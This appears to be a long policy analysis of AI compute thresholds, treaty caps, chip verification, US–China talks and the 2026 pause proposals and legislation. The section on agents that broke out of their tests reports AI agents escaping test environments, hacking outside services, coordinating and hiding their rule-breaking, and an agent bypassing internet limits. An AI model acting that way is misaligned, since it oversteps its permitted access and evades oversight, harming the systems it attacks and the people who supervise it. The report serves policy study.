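Another option is to regulate companies by their size. The state laws in California and New York already add a revenue test, which spares well-funded labs with few customers. Research spending would have been a better guide than training compute in 2025. Epoch AI, using press reports of OpenAI's projections, estimates that the company spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025. This spending rose even though the training compute for OpenAI's flagship model probably fell that year, because most of the money went on experiments. To use a test based on research spending, a regulator would need access to confidential accounts and would have to decide which experiments counted. The test would also miss a small developer that distilled a dangerous model cheaply.

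Capability tests come closest to measuring what legislators care about, but they happen too late to trigger protections against theft of the model during training. Testers can look only for dangers they have thought of, and tests often become too easy for models within months. A serious test also has to allow for a large inference budget, which makes it more expensive.

Officials must also decide which models to test. The AI Act lets the European Commission classify a model by its capabilities, but Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, expects the compute threshold to matter more in practice than the Act's text suggests, because officials can't evaluate every general-purpose model and need a shortlist. That is a strong argument for using compute thresholds and capability tests together. Officials can use compute to make the shortlist if they can also add models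 that do well in tests despite using little compute. EU law allows them to add such models, but California's SB 53 doesn't.

Some proposals would account for inference directly in the rules. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) argues for a measure that includes it, although a developer can't know before release how much its customers will use. Ord describes a second, lower threshold, perhaps 10^24 FLOP, for models given extra training to make use of heavy inference. He concedes that this would make a clear rule less clear, and it would also cover developers spending under $1 million on compute.

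Regulators could instead supervise the companies that run models. *Beyond Training* examines 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference, and finds that some commercial technology exists for 15 of them. None is adequate against a state determined to evade it. Monitoring individual requests would also intrude on users' privacy much more than checking a training run does, and it would work only where a company hosts the model. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* estimates that it takes less than a year for frontier abilities to reach freely available models that can run on a personal computer.

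## Treaty proposals that would cap training compute

Training compute is only loosely linked to ability, which is a bigger problem for a compute cap than for a reporting threshold. If a reporting threshold misses a dangerous model, officials learn about it late, whereas a cap that misses one has failed to prevent it from being built. Several groups have still proposed a cap, as part of an international treaty, because large training runs need specialised chips that inspectors can count.

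### Caps from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which name a cap on training compute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, sets the lowest cap. Two plans set the highest, one by Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute and the other, *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and others from the campaign group ControlAI.

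The table shows how much these numbers differ in practice. The durations assume H100-class chips at 35 per cent utilisation, and the costs are extrapolated from Heim and Koessler's 2024 rental price.

| Cap | Proposed by | Rental cost of a run at the cap | Time on 20,000 chips | Time on 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | Scher and colleagues | $0.7 million | 40 hours | 33 days |
| 10^25 | Al Ramiah and colleagues | $7 million | 17 days | 11 months |
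| 10^27 | Aguirre; Miotti and others | $700 million | 4.5 years | 90 years |

The lowest cap would forbid the training of models that anyone can already download. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. Scher and colleagues chose such a low number to allow for improvements in training methods, and because nobody knows how much compute a catastrophically dangerous model needs. They think setting the cap too high would be far worse than setting it too low. A cap of 10^27 would have let xAI train Grok-3 with a licence.

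The two looser plans also limit how fast a computing cluster may run, which can lower the effective cap on a training run. Miotti's limit is 10^19 FLOP/s. If that refers to top speed, it allows about 10,000 H100s, half the cluster in the example. Such a cluster would perform about 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP in a year, so a developer using one cluster for a year could reach only about a ninth of the official cap. Aguirre's speed limit is ten times higher, and the largest legal cluster would reach his cap in about eleven months.

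### A strict plan and a looser one

The MIRI plan would ban training a model with more than 10^24 FLOP. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it would also cap further training of an existing model at 10^23 FLOP, which matters because developers now get large gains at that stage. Developers would need approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and officials would monitor those runs. Smaller runs would face no controls, and people could keep using existing models.

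The treaty would require anyone who owns more than 16 H100s or their equivalent, about $500,000 of hardware in 2025, to keep them in a monitored facility. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access. Sixteen H100s would take almost six years to perform 10^24 FLOP, although someone evading the rules could try to link many small groups of chips over the internet. The treaty would also restrict research into better training methods, because otherwise models trained below the cap would keep improving. Checks on this research would include interviews with researchers and reports from whistleblowers.

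The United States and China would be the first members of the treaty's governing council, and each could gather its own evidence about the other. Members would use export controls, sanctions and visa bans to pressure countries that refused to join or broke the rules. As a last resort, they would disrupt the offender's AI development. Barnett, who co-wrote the plan, accepts that this could mean military force in extreme cases, as Yudkowsky did in 2023. The halt would last until researchers knew how to build superintelligence safely, potentially for decades.

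*A Narrow Path* proposes something closer to the licensing of a dangerous industry. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, a developer would need a licence for any run above 10^25 FLOP, or for a cluster faster than 10^17 FLOP/s, which is about 100 H100s. It would also need one to modify a model to make it more capable, however little compute that took. An authority would approve large runs before they began. Cloud companies would verify their customers' identities, and a registry would record where chips were. Inspectors would visit data centres, while satellites and electricity records would help find undeclared ones.

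Kill-switches in the hardware would let authorities shut down a cluster that broke the rules. Koopmanschap and Barten do not cover further penalties such as fines or prosecution. Al Ramiah and colleagues, whose cap lies between the other two, want chips to stop automatically at the limit and regulators to seize illicit chips and fine data centres.

### Counting chips and finding hidden ones

Verifying a compute cap involves tracking new chips, finding existing ones and checking what known chips are doing. Tracking new chips is the easiest. TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, ASML is the only maker of the machines that print them, and three companies produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Haydn Belfield notes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that this supply chain is more concentrated than the one for nuclear material, where each controlled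 product has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

Existing chips are harder to find. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for.

Satellites can reliably spot a site with about 10,000 H100s, because it draws 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers that look out of place on a small building. A site with 1,000 H100s uses the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or a hotel, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container. These estimates assume nobody is trying to hide the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a determined state could hide sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

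This matters more for some caps than for others, as the last column of the table shows. A hidden site with 1,000 chips could break the 10^24 cap in about a month, but would need 90 years to break the 10^27 cap. The 10^24 cap leaves the most room for error about which models are dangerous, but it is also by far the hardest to enforce.

Checking what known chips are doing depends partly on technology that does not exist yet. Cloud companies already record chip-hours and power use, and software can recognise AI training from such signals with 95 per cent accuracy. But according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, nobody has systematically tested that software against operators who disguise their work. The tools a treaty needs most, such as tamper-resistant meters on chips and mathematical proof of what a training run involved, are the least developed. The paper cites one estimate that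 the technology would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and that it would then take about 4 years for enough chips to carry it.

Until then, a treaty would have to rely on inspectors, cameras and the ability to switch clusters off. If inspectors could not tell what a cluster was doing, its owner would have to turn it off and let them confirm that it stayed off. This would work, but the cluster could no longer serve ordinary customers. Barnett cites the START nuclear treaties as a precedent for intrusive inspections between rivals that distrusted each other. The precedent is limited because governments may keep AI chips in secret military data centres that do much besides train models. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

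### Would a cap hand the lead to China?

In September 2026, President Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). This is the main political objection to any limit. Scher and colleagues, who support a cap, provide some of the best evidence for his position. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States alone repeated the pause that the 2023 letter requested, it would then use up its whole lead.

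They also concede that their treaty would give up that lead. American companies have far more chips, but a low cap would make most of that advantage useless, because a large cluster in either country could reach 10^24 FLOP in days. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates talks on cooperation.

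The objection is very strong against a halt in the United States alone, so it applies to domestic measures such as the pause and ban in the bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. It is weaker against a treaty that binds both countries, since the country that lost the race would be no worse off than the one that won. The dispute then depends on whether either country could cheat without detection. On the evidence above, that is a serious worry at 10^24 FLOP and a much smaller one at 10^27. Even a treaty between the two would not be enough on its own. Scher and colleagues think companies elsewhere would catch up within a couple of years unless the coalition enforced the cap worldwide.

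The second reply is that export controls make secret training harder. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. Belfield would build on these controls with a "Secure Chips Agreement", under which only states that met an international agency's safety rules could import the best chips, giving governments a reason to join. But the six-month estimate dates from late 2025, so three years of controls had not kept China far behind.

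China also wants the controls lifted. The obvious bargain is to relax them in return for safety commitments, but the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that the United States should reject any such deal, as it did in 2024. Some members of Congress want to tighten the controls further. China seems unlikely to sign a treaty enforced through those controls unless it gets chips or something equally valuable in return.

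The third reply is that neither government gains by winning a race to build something it cannot control. This is the basis of the MIRI plan, and Xi Jinping has said publicly that AI must always remain under human control. But such statements are easy to make, and a leader can believe the danger is real and still trust his own country's engineers to avoid it. The argument should persuade only leaders who think both sides are likely to lose control, and soon enough for that to matter more than falling behind.

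### The US–China talks since 2024

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and the talks achieved little. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy specialists who wanted US export controls lifted. The two governments then held no direct talks on AI safety for two years. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports that Trump and Xi agreed on a new dialogue at their Beijing summit in May 2026.

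Some American experts favored limited aims for US-China talks on AI. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommended that the two countries exchange technical practices on matters such as cyberattacks and weapons misuse. It advised against anything resembling arms control and against putting export controls on the agenda.

In late September, Trump and Xi agreed in Washington to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that they also agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with a meeting due by November. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", so the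 term does not mean that they are negotiating over machines that surpass humans.

InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out that the White House gave no start date for the channel and did not define the incidents it would cover. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country. He added that both governments would first need rules requiring their companies to report serious incidents. The federal compute-based reporting requirement in the US ended when Trump revoked Biden's order, and developers covered by California's law report to a state office.

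On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Six days later, the Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), neither government had publicly explained by 17 November who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

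Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The Chinese government's account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI. The US government had not yet published its own account when NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* appeared. The dispute over chips remained unresolved, and the two presidents expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

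Neither side has announced anything that would limit training. McGuire thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship can bear. Barnett, who wants a cap, recommends sharing information as groundwork for one, so the channel could be a useful start, though a government can send alerts without admitting foreign inspectors.

### The cost of waiting

Barnett argues that governments should prepare for a cap now, even if they do not want one yet, because several changes that would make it unenforceable are hard to undo. Chips are spreading through legal sales and smuggling, and states that expect a ban may stockpile them. Researchers are learning to train one model across many distant sites. Once somebody has trained a dangerous model, nobody can prove to a rival government that every copy is gone, since the largest open models are only about a terabyte. A few chips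 are enough to run such a model.

The slow development of monitoring hardware strengthens his case. If the hardware takes five and a half to eight years to develop and spread, and the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, that ability will need roughly 420 to 6,600 times less compute by the time the hardware is in place. An ability that takes 10^27 FLOP today would then need between 1.5 × 10^23 and 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP. A hidden site with 1,000 of today's chips could complete that training in between five days and eleven weeks. It would take longer if better methods mostly favour large runs.

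Barnett recommends measures well short of a halt. He wants governments to require location tracking on new chips, keep chip-making equipment in a few countries, fund research on monitoring and make developers report their models' abilities. Most of these measures would also help enforce export controls, so a government that opposes a cap could still adopt them.

Barnett's argument also reveals a weakness in compute caps. He considers continued progress in training methods almost impossible to reverse, and thinks that holding AI back for more than a few months would probably require limits on research as well as chips. Governments would have to decide which computer science to forbid and interview the scientists who might be doing it, which is far more intrusive than counting chips in a warehouse.

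### Who would gain power

Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty creates "some pathways for authoritarian risk", but they think the current race creates more. A government could target its critics by using its powers to inspect data centres, approve training runs and question researchers. The council would also start with two members, one of them a one-party state, and would make rules for computers in other countries. Supporters answer that a small council can change the rules quickly, and that the United States and China already control most frontier development.

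A cap's level would determine whether it protected today's leading companies. Under the MIRI plan, OpenAI could go on selling the models it had already trained, while a newcomer could not legally train one with as much compute as GPT-4, which took an estimated 2 × 10^25 FLOP. But the leaders could not build the stronger models their investors are paying for, and Barnett expects AI companies to lobby against restraint. Small firms could also use existing open models.

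A licensing system for runs between 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP would more clearly favour established companies. Belfield expects frontier rules to fall on five to ten of the world's largest companies, and he would let governments deny large stocks of chips to developers who refused oversight. Barnett wants to limit small buyers' direct purchases of chips and steer them towards renting from cloud companies. This would make chips easier to track, but it would also make small developers more dependent on firms that may compete with them. The harm to start-ups would be modest at first, since few train models that large, but it would grow if regulators lowered the licensing threshold.

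## The return of pause proposals in 2026

A treaty that caps training compute needs government support. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, tried again to build that support. By autumn 2026 AI companies were halting parts of their own work, and two members of Congress had introduced a bill to stop the rest of it.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

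The institute published its Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025. The one-sentence statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and controllably. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 signatories.

The list of signatories was much more politically mixed than the one from 2023. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's account of the launch, names the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck alongside Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, five Nobel laureates and a former president of Ireland also signed. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"*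 (2025) adds Prince Harry and the rapper will.i.am.

Bannon, a former aide to Trump, reaches Republican voters whom computer science professors do not. But his signature, like the professors' signatures in 2023, did not commit any legislator to anything.

The institute's proposed ban targeted superintelligence, so nobody would have to stop work on today's models, and the institute avoided the old argument over what counts as more powerful than GPT-4. But a developer cannot be sure before a training run whether the result will surpass people at most things, so it could break the ban without intending to. The condition for lifting the ban is also vague. Leading researchers disagree about whether advanced AI is dangerous at all, and the institute named nobody to decide when they had reached a consensus.

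### Agents that broke out of their tests

Anthropic asked for an option to pause in June 2026, mainly because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more capable successors in a loop that could speed itself up. Mint's *How artificial intelligence got better at building itself* described Anthropic's leaders as sincere, but suggested that any market leader would like its competitors to stop trying to catch up.

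Others were harsher. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, wrote that Anthropic compared its product to nuclear weapons but raced ahead anyway: "In other words, you want the government to save us from... you". Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry, called the proposal "cost-free" rhetoric ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down* (2026).

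The incidents of July gave supporters of a pause evidence that they had lacked in 2023. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when agents (copies of a model that act on their own over many steps) left their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents tried to hide their actions and acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their instructions, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

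OpenAI later admitted that they had also reached four other services. Anthropic found three cases in which Claude models had escaped contractor-run test environments and got into the systems of real organisations. A Meta model hacked another company after a mistake in a test gave it internet access. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026), the sponsors gave all of these as reasons for their bill.

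The three companies were testing existing models when the intrusions happened, not releasing products or training larger models. A halt to large training runs, which the 2023 letter and most treaty proposals would impose, would therefore not have prevented these attacks. The incidents are better evidence that developers can lose control of their systems and so should not build stronger ones yet.

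### What the employees asked for

Also in July, more than a thousand people who worked at AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government for a way to slow development. A slowdown would affect their own work, and often their own shares, whereas the signatories of the 2023 letter had mostly been outsiders telling companies what to do.

Noah Smith published *Should we pace AI self improvement*, an essay from the Institute for Progress think tank, on his blog. His introduction defines pacing as intentionally slowing the development of AI, and he thinks the biggest question in the debate is whether to curb the use of AI to design better AI. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, on the difference between a pause and pacing. Eth compares a pause to stepping on a car's brakes, and pacing to refusing to bolt a rocket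 to the back of a car already doing 65 miles an hour, at least until the driver can switch the rocket off.

On that reading, someone can sign the letter and still want better chatbots and new medicines next year. The weakness is that nobody knows how to measure the speed limit, as another commenter in the same discussion admitted.

### The companies' own pauses

OpenAI stopped some of its work first. In August it said it had suspended for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and suspended its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

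On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training bypassed the company's limits on internet access and asked an outside chatbot questions. OpenAI responded with a much broader halt, covering other training, evaluation and "inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). The halt therefore restricted the use of models OpenAI had already built, as well as training. OpenAI then shelved the planned October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

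In November, Anthropic postponed pre-training its next model until January, a delay of at least six weeks, and paused the general release of new frontier models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that the company moved staff to security and fixed over 18,000 problems in its internal systems. Chief executive Dario Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if the work was unfinished in January.

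The companies lost valuable time by pausing. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But each company chose what to stop and when to resume, and outsiders mostly had to take its word for both. Competitors could also keep going. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), and one of its managers had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. The 2023 letter had asked for a pause that was public, verifiable and common to every key developer. The 2026 pauses were public, but outsiders mostly couldn't verify them and not every key developer took part.

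### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent who sits with the Democrats, and Representative Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced their bill on 3 September and published it on 23 September. The bill (S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House) would combine a permanent ban on superintelligence with a temporary pause on advanced AI.

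The sponsors changed the definition of superintelligence in the three weeks between the announcement and the launch. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from Sanders's office, described a system whose abilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The launch press release, which the *Orlando Advocate* republished as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, described a system that exceeds human performance across most domains.

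Today's best models already match people on a broad range of written tests, so the earlier wording could have covered a product that a company was already selling. Both versions also cover any system able to disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government, regardless of how it performs on other tasks.

The sponsors would also ban "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) gives as examples helping someone design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and a model modifying its own functions. Casar added the ability to develop new AI in place of people. This part of the bill could apply long before anyone builds a superintelligence. The agents that attacked Hugging Face hid their cheating, which looks much like deceiving humans. A strict regulator might have ordered OpenAI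 to remove that ability or withdraw the model.

The pause would last until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was running and had issued safety rules. Developers would then submit their plans before building an advanced model and get final approval before releasing it. The department would monitor models throughout their life cycles, with advice from a board of scientists. It could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it.

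The Sanders–Casar bill's definition of advanced AI includes a training compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The EU imposes duties at the same threshold, whereas the bill would make it a compute cap for as long as the pause lasted. If compute alone is enough to bring a model within the definition, the pause would affect far more than the three or four leading companies, as Epoch AI's count of models above the EU's threshold shows.

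The sponsors set no end date for the pause. The EU already had officials and a finished law in 2024, and it still took more than two years after the Parliament's vote to gain its first enforcement powers. Congress would be asking a department that does not yet exist to hire experts, write rules and defend them in court. The pause seems more likely to last a year or two than six months, which is roughly the American lead over China that Scher and colleagues estimate. Casar acknowledged that people in the industry and elsewhere object to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. The bill would direct the State Department to seek an agreement and would use export controls in the meantime, but the pause would not depend on reaching one.

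The bill's penalties are far heavier than those in any other AI measure in the United States. Company decision-makers and others who recklessly broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to the punishment for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company could lose its authorisation to operate and forfeit the assets and intellectual property involved, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026). A court could also order the company to dissolve, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

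Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill under their own names. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Others who take the danger seriously held back. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI and had called for an enforceable deal with China, praised the sponsors but asked for a "more measured approach". Ro Khanna, one of the Democrats who had urged Newsom to veto SB 1047, responded by calling for an agreement with China on inspections and safety standards.

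Sanders and Bannon have worked on the same side against data centres, so a cross-party alliance is conceivable. But neither the sponsors' press release nor the November coverage of the bill names a Republican co-sponsor, and without one the bill fails the weakest of the five measures of bipartisan support. It was still in committee in November. The bill will expire when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

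### Amodei's two essays

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, between the announcement of the Sanders–Casar bill and its launch. He wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly and that safety work was falling behind. He was most worried about groups of agents acting together. He thought that within six to twelve months, a group like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

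He proposed three steps:

- Companies would admit outside evaluators with "employee-like access".
- Democratic governments and the industry would jointly govern the pace of development.
- The United States would seek safety coordination with China while keeping its export controls.

Anthropic committed immediately to hosting the evaluators. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, describes them as having desks, badges, company laptops and the freedom to publish what they find. Amodei also asked Washington for an antitrust waiver, because competitors who agree to hold back their products can look like a cartel. Constantin points out that Amodei never mentioned the EU, whose AI Act already makes much of this compulsory. The complaint is fair, but the act does not require companies to house evaluators or slow down.

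OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk replied "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan.

On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned the idea into an outline for legislation with five principles. Common Dreams (2026), a progressive news site, summarises them:

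1. Companies would have to assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally.
2. Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
3. Evaluators with employee-like access would work inside the companies.
4. A new frontier model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before anyone used it to develop more advanced successors.
5. Companies would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further.

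Amodei wants Congress to treat such a law as a minimum, leaving states largely free to adopt stronger protections. He also opposes weakening companies' liability for harm they cause through carelessness.

The waiting period is the most original of the five. Amodei compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. Its effect depends on how fast the loop is already running. Suppose a finished model helps to build its successor, and the successor then helps to build the next one, with no wait in between:

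| Time to build each successor | With a 14-day wait | With a 60-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 134 days | 180 days | 210 days |
| 30 days | 44 days | 90 days | 120 days |

If each model takes 120 days to develop, a 14-day wait makes the cycle 12 per cent longer and a 90-day wait makes it 75 per cent longer. If each takes 30 days, the 90-day wait makes the cycle four times as long. However quickly the models worked, a 90-day wait would allow at most about four new generations a year, and a 14-day wait at most 26. The rule therefore has a much smaller effect at first than it would if development accelerated.

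The waiting period would slow companies by less than the table suggests, because their older models could keep helping with research and staff could start on the next model without using the new one. A qualified agency could extend the period.

Anthropic has adopted the 14-day version for itself and may lengthen it. It exempts safety research, which Gan described as hard to tell from work on capabilities.

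Anthropic may be close to the point where the wait matters. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and estimated that by October the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times) on tasks that are easy to measure. METR's best guess is that Anthropic's use of its own AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the gain. But Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80 per cent figure, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement.

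### Why Amodei rejects a pause

Amodei wrote in November that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes developers can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

Amodei's first reason is much weaker against a pause that China joined. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz asked Amodei to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country took part. If he would not, his case rests on the other two reasons, and Mowshowitz found no argument in Amodei's essay that Anthropic can build such systems safely, or that it would notice in time if it could not.

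Amodei's plan still contains something like a pause, since a company that failed a safety threshold could not advance and the government could block a model that testers found unsafe. Sanders and Casar's bill would stop all advanced development until a department has written rules, while Amodei's principles would let each company continue until it fails a test. The choice between them depends heavily on how much one trusts the tests.

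Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, argue that judging models one at a time is bound to fail because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine what a future model will be able to do. Andrew Yoon, of the safety group CivAI, thinks the proposed waiting periods would still let the industry get "dangerously close" to full recursive self-improvement. Casar's answer was that blog posts are nice but laws are better.

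### Do the rules favour the leading companies?

People who want less regulation and people who want more both accused Amodei of protecting the leading AI companies, but in different senses. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, argued that companies with large legal teams would write rules that only they could afford to follow. He also complained that Amodei had written at length about controlling AI without discussing how to control the officials who could switch it off. Westover and Sheffield feared "safety-washing or regulatory capture", in which companies go on taking the same risks with official approval.

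Le Pogam's version is weaker against the waiting period than against the rest of the plan. Anthropic's own rule applies only to models that advance the frontier. If Congress copied it, a start-up whose model trailed the leaders would not have to wait, while the company with the best model would lose some of its lead. But audits, risk assessments and resident evaluators cost roughly the same for a small developer as for a large one, so they weigh more on a newcomer that reaches the frontier. A revenue test like the one in the California and New York laws would deal with most of that problem.

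Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, agreed with much of the essay, but his criticism was more damaging because it concerned what Anthropic had done. The only federal bill he knew Anthropic had supported was an industry draft from October, which would have preempted certain state AI laws and let the government block a dangerous model only when it threatened imminent catastrophe. Both provisions contradict what Amodei asked for a few weeks later. Bullock proposed that someone write the strong federal bill described in the essay and that Anthropic then say publicly whether it supported the bill.

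Anthropic had written one safety framework to comply with SB 53 and kept another for its own use. Mowshowitz took this as a sign that a company that wanted to could comply with a reporting law only on paper. He also thought the laboratories had not given the evaluators the full access they had promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

### The Trump administration's position

President Trump made his approach official on 2 June, before the July intrusions, when he signed Executive Order 14409. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) attributes American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the order directs agencies to protect federal systems against attacks that use AI and to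 work with companies on security.

The order also set up a voluntary process for developers to share frontier models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Trump's officials may see some of the information Biden's order required companies to report, but companies can decline to share it.

The administration also opposes new AI regulators abroad. On 1 and 2 September, the G20 countries endorsed principles at a meeting hosted by two of Trump's officials. Under these principles, governments should apply existing rules for each industry and not create bodies specifically for AI, Forkast reports. The next day, Sanders and Casar proposed a new department for AI. Later that month, Trump told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and that "whoever wins superintelligence wins".

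He did accept some oversight on 29 September, when he and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026) that the companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Amodei wrote that the accord recommended steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

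No court can enforce the accord, and it does not require anyone to slow down. It is useful because a Republican president has publicly accepted that AI companies need outside auditors, which makes it harder for his party to call an audit requirement extreme. In October he put Jay Clayton in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (October 2026).

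### The midterms and the next Congress

The AI industry had been preparing for the November elections for more than a year. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates), started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It wanted one light national framework in place of state laws, and it set up affiliates to support candidates in each party. Its first target was Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act.

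Anthropic funded the other side, giving $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Its founders are two former congressmen, Republican Chris Stewart and Democrat Brad Carson. AI companies were therefore spending against one another as well as against regulation, and both groups sought allies in both parties. The donation also complicates Bullock's picture of a company whose lobbying only weakens the rules, though funding candidates is not the same as supporting a particular bill.

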